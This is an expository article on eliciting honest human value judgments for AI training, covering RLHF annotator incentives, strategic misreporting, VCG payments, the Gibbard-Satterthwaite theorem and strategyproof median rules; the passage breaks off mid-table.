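# Eliciting Honest Value Judgments for AI Training Without Paying for Honesty

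## Who supplies value judgments for AI training, and why they might misreport

Large language models learn how to behave partly from people's judgments. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, which inclines it to reproduce whatever they contained, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers then ask people which outputs are better, or which written principles a model should follow, and use the answers to change its behaviour.

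People who supply value judgments have their own interests, and honesty does not always serve those interests. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules under which self-interested people still reveal what they know or want. Its standard remedy for misreporting is a payment that depends on the answer. Such payments are often unavailable or unwelcome for value judgments, so designers have to make honesty worthwhile in some other way.

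### From comparisons to a trained model

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, annotators, the people a developer hires to judge outputs, rank responses by some criterion such as harmfulness. If several annotators judged the same response, the developer then combines their judgments, for instance by majority. Next, the developer fits a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

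The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links comparisons to scores. Let a prompt $x$ have two candidate responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The developer trains the reward model by finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that pooling comparisons from people who disagree produces one score that weighs those people against each other by some rule, whether or not the developer intended it, rather than a neutral "human preference". Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the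 comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

Judgments also enter training through a constitution, a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against the list, and AI-generated comparisons replace human labels about harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a prominent example. Azar (2026) reported in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. Company staff usually choose the principles, but in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group selected to be representative chooses them. One sentence in a constitution can affect a great many AI-generated comparisons, so a person who gets a sentence added or excluded has far more influence than a person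 who labels a single pair.

### Annotators and contributors

Annotation is often precarious work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and gather data, describes Anthropic's 2022 workforce as mainly US-based workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The company chose prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement. For later models, it used outside platforms that engage and manage the workers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of comparisons, used the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Translated pays active annotators at least the local minimum wage and lets them appeal bad ratings and disciplinary action. Workers in this position have good reason to care about their pace and next rating, and much less reason to care whether a chatbot becomes slightly more formal.

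Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this worker as someone who saves effort. On each item the annotator either takes care, and then answers according to the true preference probability $p$, or flips a coin. An annotator who takes care over a share $\eta$ of the items will therefore choose the first response with probability

$$\eta p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\eta)$$

If annotators judge carefully on half the items and choose at random between two options on the rest, a 90% preference shows up in the data as 70%. Careful judgment takes effort from the annotator, but the company sees only the labels.

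A contributor is a member of the public or an expert who proposes or votes on principles, usually because they care about the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses people with this motive, although it calls them labelers. Each has a private view of what the model should do and misreports comparisons to move the final model toward that view. The paper proves that one such person can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost worthless to the group. In its example, one person who disagrees with the others gains influence over everything else by overstating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that person, cares about. The result is theoretical and is not evidence of how often annotators try this.

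People can exaggerate their preferences under the Bradley-Terry model because the fitted scores depend on how consistently a person prefers one kind of response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a limiting case where people can misstate only which side they favour and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a rule under which nobody gains by lying.

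A person's job title does not determine how they behave. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic as soon as they understand how the developer combines their answers, and an annotator with firm political views may act like a contributor on political items. A contributor judging a fortieth proposed principle may act like a tired annotator. Ordinary users, who are unvetted and have no wage or contract to lose, fit neither description well. *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines users' comparisons as training data and notes that most earlier work on annotation incentives assumed contracted professionals.

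### Strategy, carelessness and missing opinions

A bad answer can arise in three ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

In strategic misreporting, a person reports a view they don't hold because doing so gets them a better result. A contributor does this to get the outcome they want, while an annotator may do it to get paid. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and describe a pattern they call performative alignment, in which workers in the Global South, under threat of non-payment, suppress their own cultural judgment and guess what the requester wants. The remedy is to change what follows from a report so that people gain nothing by misreporting.

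A careless annotator could have formed a judgment but did not take the trouble. The designer has to detect care or make it worth the effort, because a better voting rule does not help when the answers are random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a monetary bonus for annotators whose work passes a statistical test.

Some people answer without holding an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, call this a "non-attitude", a term from survey research. In one dataset, the same annotator rated an identical exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems salient. For example, another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West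 is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and who perform consistently on clear-cut items. If they are right, incentives can do little to fix this problem. A reward cannot elicit a view that does not exist, and a reward for consistency may only teach people to remember their earlier answers. Better questions and permission to say "don't know" are more promising, and repeated questions can measure how large the problem is.

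### What an honest answer is

Honesty also depends on what the developer is asking for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can play.

Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The team used 75% agreement with its own labels as a soft cut-off for annotators. An honest annotator in this role sincerely predicts what the designers would say. An annotator who instead reports their own contrary moral conviction has misunderstood the job.

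Under *evidence*, annotators tell the designers something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's standards. Anthropic's 2022 work leans this way, since crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. An annotator who reports honestly on community standards may have to say that most people would find a joke offensive, even while personally finding it harmless.

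Under *authority*, annotators help decide what the system should do because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose claim to decide rests on random or representative selection and on the designers' consent to be bound. An annotator is then honest when their answer states their own will, and no one else's answer can show that answer to be wrong.

The workers in Munir and colleagues' review who guess what the requester wants are doing their job if the pipeline is an extension one, but in an authority pipeline their guessing defeats the purpose of asking them. Coyne considers designer-supplied answers a fair quality check under extension, but advises against using either those answers or agreement between annotators as a check when the aim is to record a population's preferences or to exercise authority.

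Real pipelines rarely keep the roles apart. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whose sense of those words to apply. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though nobody has tested this directly. Coyne proposes assigning the roles by subject: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversy. On political controversy, contributors also have the most to gain from misreporting, and designers have the least to check their reports against.

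### Incentive properties

A **mechanism** is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, and sometimes into rewards for those who reported. A **transfer** is a payment that depends on what a person reports, so an annotator's fixed hourly wage is not a transfer.

A mechanism is **strategyproof** if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $f$ for the mechanism, $t_i$ for person $i$'s true view, $r_i$ for any other report, $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports and $u_i$ for the benefit to $i$. The condition is

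$$u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for every } i,\ r_i \text{ and } r_{-i}$$

Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* illustrates it with the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder who offered 6 wins and pays 4. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win, but the price they would pay depends only on the other bids, so nobody gains by bidding above or below what the item is worth to them.

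A **truthful equilibrium** is a weaker condition, under which honesty is each person's best choice if the others are honest. The inequality therefore only has to hold when $r_{-i}$ is truthful. Other equilibria may also exist, including ones where everyone gives the same lazy answer.

Neither property guarantees a good outcome. For example, a rule that ignores every report is strategyproof. Designers therefore also consider social welfare, the sum or average of everyone's benefits from the outcome. The definition of strategyproofness also assumes that people know their own views, so it leaves out two of the three faults.

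### The solution with money

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows what payments can achieve. It considers a provider that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as a company's departments or a city's hospitals. Each group reports its size and a reward model expressing its preferences. The provider then picks the model with the highest total value to the groups, minus a penalty for differing from the original model.

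Without charges, lying pays under most circumstances. A group that sees some value in every response, and more in some than in others, gains by understating the value of the one it likes least. The cure is to charge each group for the harm its report does to the rest:

$$\text{charge}_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i)$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the welfare of everyone except $i$, again net of the penalty. This adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which generalises the second-price auction. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose one hospital values model A at 6 and model B at nothing, while the others together value B at 5 and A at nothing. Model A wins, and the first hospital pays 5. Had it really valued A at 4 and claimed 6, it would have paid 5 for something worth 4.

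Sun and colleagues tried the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small open model, with pairs of simulated groups. One pair valued harmlessness and humour, and another valued the quality and faithfulness of summaries. A group that exaggerated its size, or its differences from the other group, got a model it liked better. Once they subtracted the charge, truthful reporting gave the best result in every case. The charge was only calculated, and no money changed hands. The finding that simple exaggeration benefits a group when nothing offsets it carries over to a setting without payments, but the finding about truthful reporting does not, because it depended entirely on the charge.

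The scheme also takes a lot of compute, because calculating each group's charge requires training another model without that group. Ten groups therefore require ten more training runs. Sun and colleagues offer several shortcuts. One reuses checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee.

### Why designers look for alternatives

Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical in real-world applications". One difficulty is that a bonus for accuracy requires known correct answers, and Liu and colleagues observe that preference data usually has none, because annotators may legitimately differ. The finished model's performance can't replace those answers, since it reflects everyone's labels at once and is only known late. VCG charges don't require correct answers, but they do require people to put a money value on, say,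 a chatbot's willingness to discuss abortion.

Under VCG, participants pay the organiser. This may suit hospitals that are buying a service, but annotators expect to be paid, and few volunteers would pay to give their opinion of a constitution. According to Stanford's chapter, VCG is also vulnerable to collusion and fake identities, both of which threaten open online votes too.

A more fundamental objection to buying votes is that when influence depends on willingness to pay, a rich participant's mild preference can defeat a poor participant's strong one. That is tolerable in an auction, but it undermines any process whose authority comes from representing the public.

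Several things can stand in for money. The *outcome* can reward honesty when people care about it. Median rules, lotteries and vote budgets all work this way, within limits that voting theorists have proved, but they give an annotator who is indifferent to the result no incentive to be honest. *Weight*, meaning influence over later decisions, appeals to mostly the same people. *Access* means an invitation to the next round or to better tasks. For a hired annotator, access to further work is an indirect form of payment, and a scheme that withdraws it for unusual answers can recreate the pressure to conform that Munir and colleagues describe.

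*Standing* covers ratings, reputation and marks. Stanford's chapter describes work by Jason Hartline and colleagues on students who grade one another and earn points towards their own grades. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every piece of work 80% could score 96% as a grader without reading any of it. Rewarding students with marks instead of money made this rule no harder to game. Hartline's team redesigned it to widen the gap between the scores for careful and lazy grading, and the grades became more accurate.

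## What no voting rule can do without payments

A VCG charge makes people pay for the effect of their report. Without such a charge, a voting rule can influence voters only through the result, and theorists showed in the 1970s that this is rarely enough to ensure that no voter can gain by voting dishonestly.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that when voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules that pick a single winner are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

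Suppose nine contributors are choosing how a chatbot should handle questions about abortion. Option A is to summarise the main positions, B is to decline to answer, and C is to argue for one side. The option with the most votes wins, and a tie between A and B goes to B, the more cautious of the two. Four people vote for A and four for B. The ninth likes C best, then A, then B. If the ninth person votes honestly for C, A and B tie and B wins, which is that person's worst result. If they vote for A instead, A wins and they get their second choice.

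The ninth contributor can work this out only by knowing roughly how the others will vote. Carson and Groves use a voter with the same ranking to show that news about other people's views can change a person's best answer. Their example appears in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), a commentary on their 2007 paper about when survey answers are honest. Under a most-votes-wins rule, a voter who has no idea how the others will vote does best by naming their true favourite. A public consultation that displays running totals removes this reason to vote honestly.

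Changing the ballot format does not help, because Gibbard's theorem covers star ratings, points and pairwise comparisons as well as rankings. The theorem does not apply to VCG because VCG's outcomes include money and its designers assume that everybody values money in the same simple way, which rules out most of the preferences the theorem allows. The theorem shows only that opportunities to gain by lying exist, not how often they arise or whether people notice them.

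Adding a lottery widens the choice of rules a little. In 1977 Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule involving chance is equivalent to one that picks at random among simpler rules, with odds fixed in advance. Each simpler rule either depends on one person's ballot alone or chooses between two options that the designer picked beforehand (a "duple" rule). The best-known lottery is random dictatorship, which draws one participant and does what that person wants. A ballot matters only if the lottery picks its owner, and then it settles the result, so a false ballot can only hurt the person who cast it.

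### Manipulating methods built for disagreement

Kleine Buening and colleagues extended these results to RLHF. In their model, $k$ labelers each judge a fixed set of comparisons. Every response has measurable features, and each labeler has a private weight for each feature. A labeler's benefit from a response is the weighted sum of its features. To lie, a labeler picks false weights and answers every comparison as a person with those weights would.

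Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF are both designed for people who disagree. The first picks the model with the highest total benefit, using cautious estimates of what each labeler wants. The second picks the model that is best for whoever benefits least. Neither is strategyproof, and the proof for each is a small example with two labelers and two responses.

In the example for Pessimistic Social Welfare, labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with true weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about the second, with true weights (0, 1). Response $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2), and response $b$ has (3/4, 0).

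| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true benefit | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true benefit | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Total with honest reports** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Labeler 1's claimed benefit, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total with labeler 1's false report** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

With honest reports, the method selects $a$. If labeler 1, who is indifferent to the second feature, pretends to dislike it, the method selects $b$ instead. Labeler 1's real benefit then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0. If the first feature were accuracy and the second warmth, labeler 1 would lie by consistently marking down friendly responses. The same false report also manipulates MaxMin-RLHF when labeler 2's true weights are (1/2, 1/2). Labeler 1 appears to get no benefit from $a$, so the method switches to $b$ to protect the person who seems worst off.

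The damage can be much greater than a quarter of the total, even when a single dissenter exaggerates about a feature that nobody values. Suppose ten of eleven labelers each get a benefit of about 0.099 from response $a$, for a total of 0.99, and nothing from response $b$. The eleventh gets nothing from $a$ and 0.1 from $b$. Response $b$ also has a large amount of the irrelevant feature, and by claiming to want that feature as strongly as the method permits, the eleventh labeler gives $b$ a reported value of 0.995. The method picks $b$, and the total benefit drops from 0.99 to 0.1. By adjusting the numbers, Kleine Buening and colleagues can bring the remaining benefit as close to zero as they like.

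This construction works because ten honest people with mild preferences together count for slightly less than one person who claims the strongest preference the method accepts. A tighter cap on how much one person's report can count would limit the harm here, but it would also reduce the influence of people who really do feel strongly. Both this example and the one in the table are purely mathematical and assume unlimited data, so the failures do not come from noisy estimates.

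### The cost of a strategyproof method

A developer might respond by insisting on a method that nobody can manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this has a high price. In the worst case, any strategyproof method satisfies

$$\frac{\text{welfare of the model it trains}}{\text{welfare of the best possible model}} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

With ten labelers, the guarantee is at most 10% of the achievable welfare, and with a thousand it is at most 0.1%, no matter how much data each person provides.

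The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt and one response for each option on the ballot. A labeler's benefit is 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second, and almost nothing from the rest. If a training method is strategyproof on problems like this, the voting rule it implies is strategyproof too. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either always follow one labeler's ranking or have at most two possible outcomes.

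Both possibilities can lead to very bad choices. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else, while their second choice is everyone else's first. The favourite produces a total benefit of 1, while the second choice would have produced almost $k$. A rule confined to two options does no better when everyone finds both nearly worthless and would have liked a third.

For methods that use chance, the appendix covers probability mixtures of dictatorial rules and duples. In the proof, each labeler has a different favourite that is almost worthless to the others, and all labelers share the same second choice, a compromise worth nearly $k$ in total. The dictatorial rules never select this compromise, because it is nobody's favourite. The duples could select it, but there are many possible compromises and a lottery over pairs cannot give all of them a substantial probability, so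 the worst case uses one that the lottery almost never picks. Getting within one percentage point of the bound takes at least 400 candidate compromises, and a language model can produce far more different responses than that.

Gibbard's 1977 result allows some rules that this argument leaves out. For example, a designer could draw one labeler and then toss a coin between that person's top two options. This rule is strategyproof, and in the appendix's example it would select the compromise half the time and achieve about half the best total. In a harder example, where the compromise ranks third behind two private favourites, the rule's share of the best total falls back to $1/k$. The bound may well hold for all strategyproof lotteries, but the published argument proves it only for mixtures of dictatorial rules and duples.

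The bound describes the worst case, so it does not predict results for a typical group. If 60% of labelers share a favourite, random dictatorship selects it 60% of the time. The proof also gives every response its own feature, so that labelers can rank the responses in any order. Real responses share features, and people who like one concise answer tend to like other concise answers.

### Why a single yes-or-no vote is safe

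The theorem applies only when there are three or more options. With two, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw four conditions for an honest answer from Carson and Groves's 2007 paper:

1. The voter cares about the outcome.
2. The authority can make voters bear the cost of the outcome.
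3. The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single proposal.
4. More yes votes never make the proposal less likely to pass, and sometimes make it more likely.

Let $P$ be the probability that the proposal passes, and let $U_{\text{yes}}$ and $U_{\text{no}}$ be the voter's benefit if it passes or fails. The gain from lying is

$$\big(P_{\text{lie}} - P_{\text{truth}}\big)\big(U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}\big)$$

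For a supporter, the second bracket is positive. The first is zero or negative, because a supporter lies by voting no. For an opponent, both signs flip. The product is therefore never positive, whatever the other voters do.

In a draft of the 2007 paper, printed in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Groves and Mark Machina argue that an advisory vote creates the same incentives as a binding one if officials become more likely to act as support grows. This matters for constitutions because a developer who consults the public will rarely promise to adopt whatever wins. A survey of a sample can also replace a vote of the whole public.

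Condition 2 requires that people cannot opt out later. If a charity asks whether people would donate to a new project, anyone who likes the project should say yes, since that encourages the charity to start and doesn't commit them to donating. Similarly, if a developer asked about an optional feature, users could say yes to keep the option open without having to use it, so the answers would overstate demand. A principle that governs the model for everyone does not have this problem because users cannot opt out of it.

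Condition 3 fails more easily than it seems to, because a vote with two answers can have three possible results. The draft describes school boards that can propose only a smaller budget after voters reject the first one. Somebody who prefers the first budget to no change may still vote against it to get a smaller one they like even more. A contributor who expects the organisers to redraft a rejected principle has a similar reason to vote against an acceptable version.

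### Why many linked questions are not

An annotator also answers two-way questions, often hundreds of them. The annotator could answer every one honestly if each settled a separate matter, but the developer pools the answers into one model.

Carson, Groves and Machina illustrate the difficulty with a survey in which residents compare pairs of air pollution levels, each with its own cost and health effects. The city will end up with a single level, so officials need a rule for combining the answers. Under most such rules, a resident's best answer to one pair depends on the other pairs and on how other residents will answer. Sometimes a resident does better by rejecting their favourite level in a particular comparison.

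Vossler and colleagues worked out conditions under which people have no reason to answer a series of yes-or-no questions dishonestly. Each proposal must match exactly one policy that the authorities might adopt, and at most one policy can go ahead. A vote on one proposal must also leave the chances of all the others unchanged. A reward model violates the last requirement by design, because developers fit it so that a judgment about one pair of responses carries over to prompts that no annotator has seen. Labeler 1 exploited this by marking down a feature in some comparisons to change which response won elsewhere.

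Asking repeatedly also gives people a chance to answer strategically. Carson and Groves note that people who have seen the same public good at a lower price may refuse a higher price they would otherwise have accepted. Contributors who see several wordings of one principle could likewise hold out for the version they like best.

A known remedy is to draw one question at random and act only on the answers to it. McNair, Bennett and Hensher describe this as the only way to make a series of such questions strategyproof when the majority decides. It works in a laboratory, where participants can watch the draw, but Carson and Groves doubt that survey respondents would believe an organisation would pay for all those answers and then discard most of them. A developer training a reward model would have the same credibility problem and a good reason to keep the data.

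The number of questions does seem to affect real answers. *A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions* reports a survey about putting overhead power and telephone wires underground, in which some respondents answered one yes-or-no question and others answered four. The longer series changed the preferences that people stated. They may have answered strategically, or the later questions may have given them new information about likely costs.

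### Believing that answers count

The argument for honesty in a single vote assumes that voters think their answers might change something they care about. Carson and Groves call a question that meets this condition *consequential*. If people believe that nobody will act on their answers, or do not care what happens, every answer serves them equally well and economic theory does not predict which one they will give. Many hired annotators may be in this position.

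Vossler and colleagues tested the role of this belief in Quebec in 2009. They recruited 220 people, mostly through university mailing lists, and asked each to vote yes or no on twelve tree-planting projects. Each project had a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. Participants received a flat cash fee on arrival, regardless of how they voted.

Three groups received C$100 each and cast votes that had real consequences. If a project went ahead, they paid its cost and the organisers had the trees planted. In one group, dice selected a project and then determined whether it went ahead, with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. Another group's votes went into a bag as coloured poker chips, and one draw decided the result. The third group did not learn the rule until after voting. A fourth group received C$50 and voted on the same projects, but their votes could not lead to any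 payment or tree planting. The researchers told all four groups that policymakers would see the results.

The three paying groups valued the projects about equally, and keeping the rule secret made no significant difference to those values. The fourth group's answers implied higher values, averaging C$59.63 for a medium-sized project, against C$45.05 in the dice group. The researchers also asked everyone how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the fourth group, 30 of the 55 people expected at least a moderate influence, and the values implied by their answers did not differ significantly from those of the paying groups.

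The fourth group most closely resembles a public vote on a constitution, since its members received a flat fee and could only hope to influence policy. The result suggests that people can answer honestly without being paid for each answer if they think somebody will listen. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured belief without varying it, so believers and doubters may have differed in other ways. With a group of only 30, the study also could have missed a real difference. Vossler and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold on a "hotly debated topic where participants have entrenched political views". Many of the principles people would most want to influence in a constitution are like that.

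Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, varied the stakes directly in a field vote on providing a public good and also found that people behaved as the theory predicts. In Carson and Groves's summary of the team's earlier results, the share voting yes was the same at every positive probability that the vote would bind and differed only when that probability was zero. The incentive was a chance of deciding the outcome, which a developer can offer without paying for answers.

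The same experiments suggest caution about linked questions, because people changed their answers to a question about only one decision when the team openly tied that decision to another. In Quebec, by contrast, just one person in the unpaid group reported taking other people's votes into account. Vossler and colleagues suspect that the process was too opaque for participants to work out how lying could help them. Many annotators are probably in a similar position, since they cannot see how one label changes a model. An organised group of contributors with time to study the rules might find a way to benefit from lying.

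People may also trust that officials will act but doubt that the policy will work. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, which extends the Quebec study's framework, models such respondents as multiplying a proposal's full value by the chance that it will be delivered. Someone who would value a project at C$40 but gives it an even chance of success would state C$20. In a vote on a principle with no cost attached, that discount would weaken a contributor's interest but would not change a yes vote to a no.

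### Ways around the theorem

Designers can escape these results by dropping one of their assumptions. The most direct way is to restrict the preferences people are assumed to have. If everyone has one ideal point on a scale, such as how formal a chatbot should be, the median of the reported ideal points is strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues base their algorithm on medians, with an added assumption about which models are available. The median's guarantee depends on the single-scale assumption, which many disputes about values do not satisfy.

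*Using chance* keeps the rule strategyproof whatever preferences people have. The designer accepts the poor worst case and hopes that the actual group's preferences are more alike than those of the group in the proof.

*Rationing votes* discourages exaggeration. A contributor with a fixed number of votes to spread over many principles can put more on one only by putting fewer on others, so they cannot claim to care intensely about all of them. But people can still gain by moving votes away from contests they expect to win anyway.

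Designers can also *score or check the reports themselves*. The theorem assumes that voters care only about which option wins. An annotator who also cares about their rating, or about how much their future reports will count, has another reason to answer well. To score or check an answer, the designer needs something to compare it with, such as a later event, a known correct label or what other people said.

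The remaining possibility is to *settle for a truthful equilibrium*. This gives the designer many more mechanisms to choose from, but each person's reason to be honest then depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

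## Median rules

Suppose five contributors are deciding how readily a model should refuse borderline requests, on a scale from 1 (almost never) to 10 (at the slightest doubt). Their ideal points are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the developer takes the mean, the result is 5.2, but the contributor at 6 can raise it to exactly 6 by falsely reporting 10. If the developer takes the median, the result is 5. Any report above 5 from that contributor leaves it unchanged, and any report below 5 moves it further from 6.

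The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the median here because preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences need not be symmetric. For example, someone whose ideal is 5 may prefer 9 to 4 if they worry much more about a permissive model than a cautious one.

### Moulin's theorem

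Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the strategyproof rules that ask each person only for an ideal point, treat everyone alike, and never choose an outcome if another would suit everybody better. Every such rule takes the median of people's reports together with some fixed ballots that the designer chose in advance, which later writers call phantoms. In the version in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020), $n$ voters have $n-1$ phantoms, so there is always a middle ballot.

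With five contributors there are four phantoms, and their positions determine what sort of rule it is:

| Positions of the four phantoms | Result for 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 1 and two at 10 | 5 | The ordinary median |
| One at 1 and three at 10 | 6 | The second-highest report wins |
| All four at 10 | 9 | The highest report wins |
| 2.8, 4.6, 6.4 and 8.2 | 5 | Extreme groups get a proportional say |

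A developer who wanted to make it hard for the model to become more permissive could therefore put more phantoms at 10, and honesty would still be everyone's best policy. The evenly spaced phantoms in the last row matter most when opinion is polarised. If three people want 1 and two want 10, the ordinary median is 1, exactly what the majority wants. With evenly spaced phantoms, the result is 4.6, the same as the mean. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) proves that the rule with evenly spaced phantoms is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this sense.

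*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses a classical idea that helps explain why medians work. A rule is strategyproof exactly when other people's reports fix a menu of possible outcomes for each person and the rule picks that person's favourite from the menu. The contributor at 6 faces reports of 2, 4, 5 and 9, so their menu under the median runs from 4 to 5. They like 5 best, and an honest report gets them 5. Under the mean, their menu runs from 4.2 to 6, but an honest report gets them 5.2 even though 6 is available.

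Groups can't gain by lying either. If the contributors at 6 and 9 both report 10, the median is still 5. To raise it, they would need help from somebody at 5 or below, who would be worse off with a higher median.

### How close a rule without payments can come

In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) proposed measuring how much a designer gives up by requiring honesty without payments. They divide the loss from a rule's outcome by the smallest possible loss and report the worst case. A ratio of 1 means the rule always finds the best outcome, and a ratio of 2 means its loss can be up to twice the minimum.

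The main example is choosing where on a street to put a library. Each resident's loss is their distance from it. If the aim is to minimise the total distance, the median has a ratio of 1, so ensuring honesty doesn't increase the total. For the five contributors, the total distance is 9 at the median and 9.2 at the mean.

Strategyproofness requires a greater sacrifice if the aim is to minimize the largest distance from anyone's ideal. The best point is then 5.5, halfway between the extremes of 2 and 9, where nobody is more than 3.5 from their ideal. But the contributor at 9 can move the midpoint to 6 by reporting 10. Taking the lowest report is strategyproof, but it leaves that contributor 7 points away, twice the maximum distance at the midpoint.

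No strategyproof rule that doesn't use randomness can guarantee better than this factor of 2. Suppose two people want 0 and 1, and a rule picks 0.6. If the second person instead wants 0.6, the best point is 0.3, and a rule with a ratio below 2 must pick something strictly between 0 and 0.6. The second person could then get exactly 0.6 by claiming to want 1, so the rule isn't strategyproof. The same argument works for any other point the rule might pick when the two people want 0 and 1.

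A lottery that takes the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint otherwise does a little better. Its ratio is 3/2, which Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove is the best any strategyproof lottery can achieve. With payments, a designer could use the midpoint itself and charge each person for how far their report moved it. The contributor at 9 would pay for 1.5 points, because their report moves the midpoint from 4 to 5.5.

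Between these two aims lie others that give more weight to large distances without looking only at the largest. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) measures cost by raising each distance to the power $p$, adding the results and taking the $p$-th root. The median's ratio is then

$$2^{\,1-\frac{1}{p}}$$

and no strategyproof rule without chance has a lower one. The ratio is 1 for the plain total, about 1.41 when $p$ is 2, and close to 2 when $p$ is very large.

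A developer may be able to offer only a few settings, such as 3, 6 and 9. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* shows that choosing the available setting nearest to the median is still strategyproof if ties are broken in a fixed way and each person judges settings by their distance from that person's own ideal.

### Several scales at once

A model's behaviour has many aspects, and Moulin described the extension to two dimensions as difficult. The usual approach is to take the median on each scale separately, which is called the coordinate-wise median. It is strategyproof if people judge each scale independently and the developer can deliver any combination of results.

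People often don't judge scales independently. A contributor may want short answers from a formal model and long ones from a chatty model. Their best report about length then depends on what result they expect from the vote on formality.

The coordinate-wise median can also miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose one contributor wants a model with only humour, another only warmth, and a third only detail. Two of the three oppose each feature, so the median model has none of them. If people judge models by straight-line distance from their ideal, the median model is 1 unit from each ideal, while a model with a third of each feature is 0.82 units from each.

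Sometimes the medians do not describe a possible outcome. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example in which three people divide a budget of 100 among three projects, and each person splits it equally between a different pair. The median for every project is 50, so the medians add up to 150.

An obvious repair is to scale the medians up or down until they fit the budget, but this makes lying profitable again. In another of their examples, five people have these ideal allocations:

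| Voter | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |

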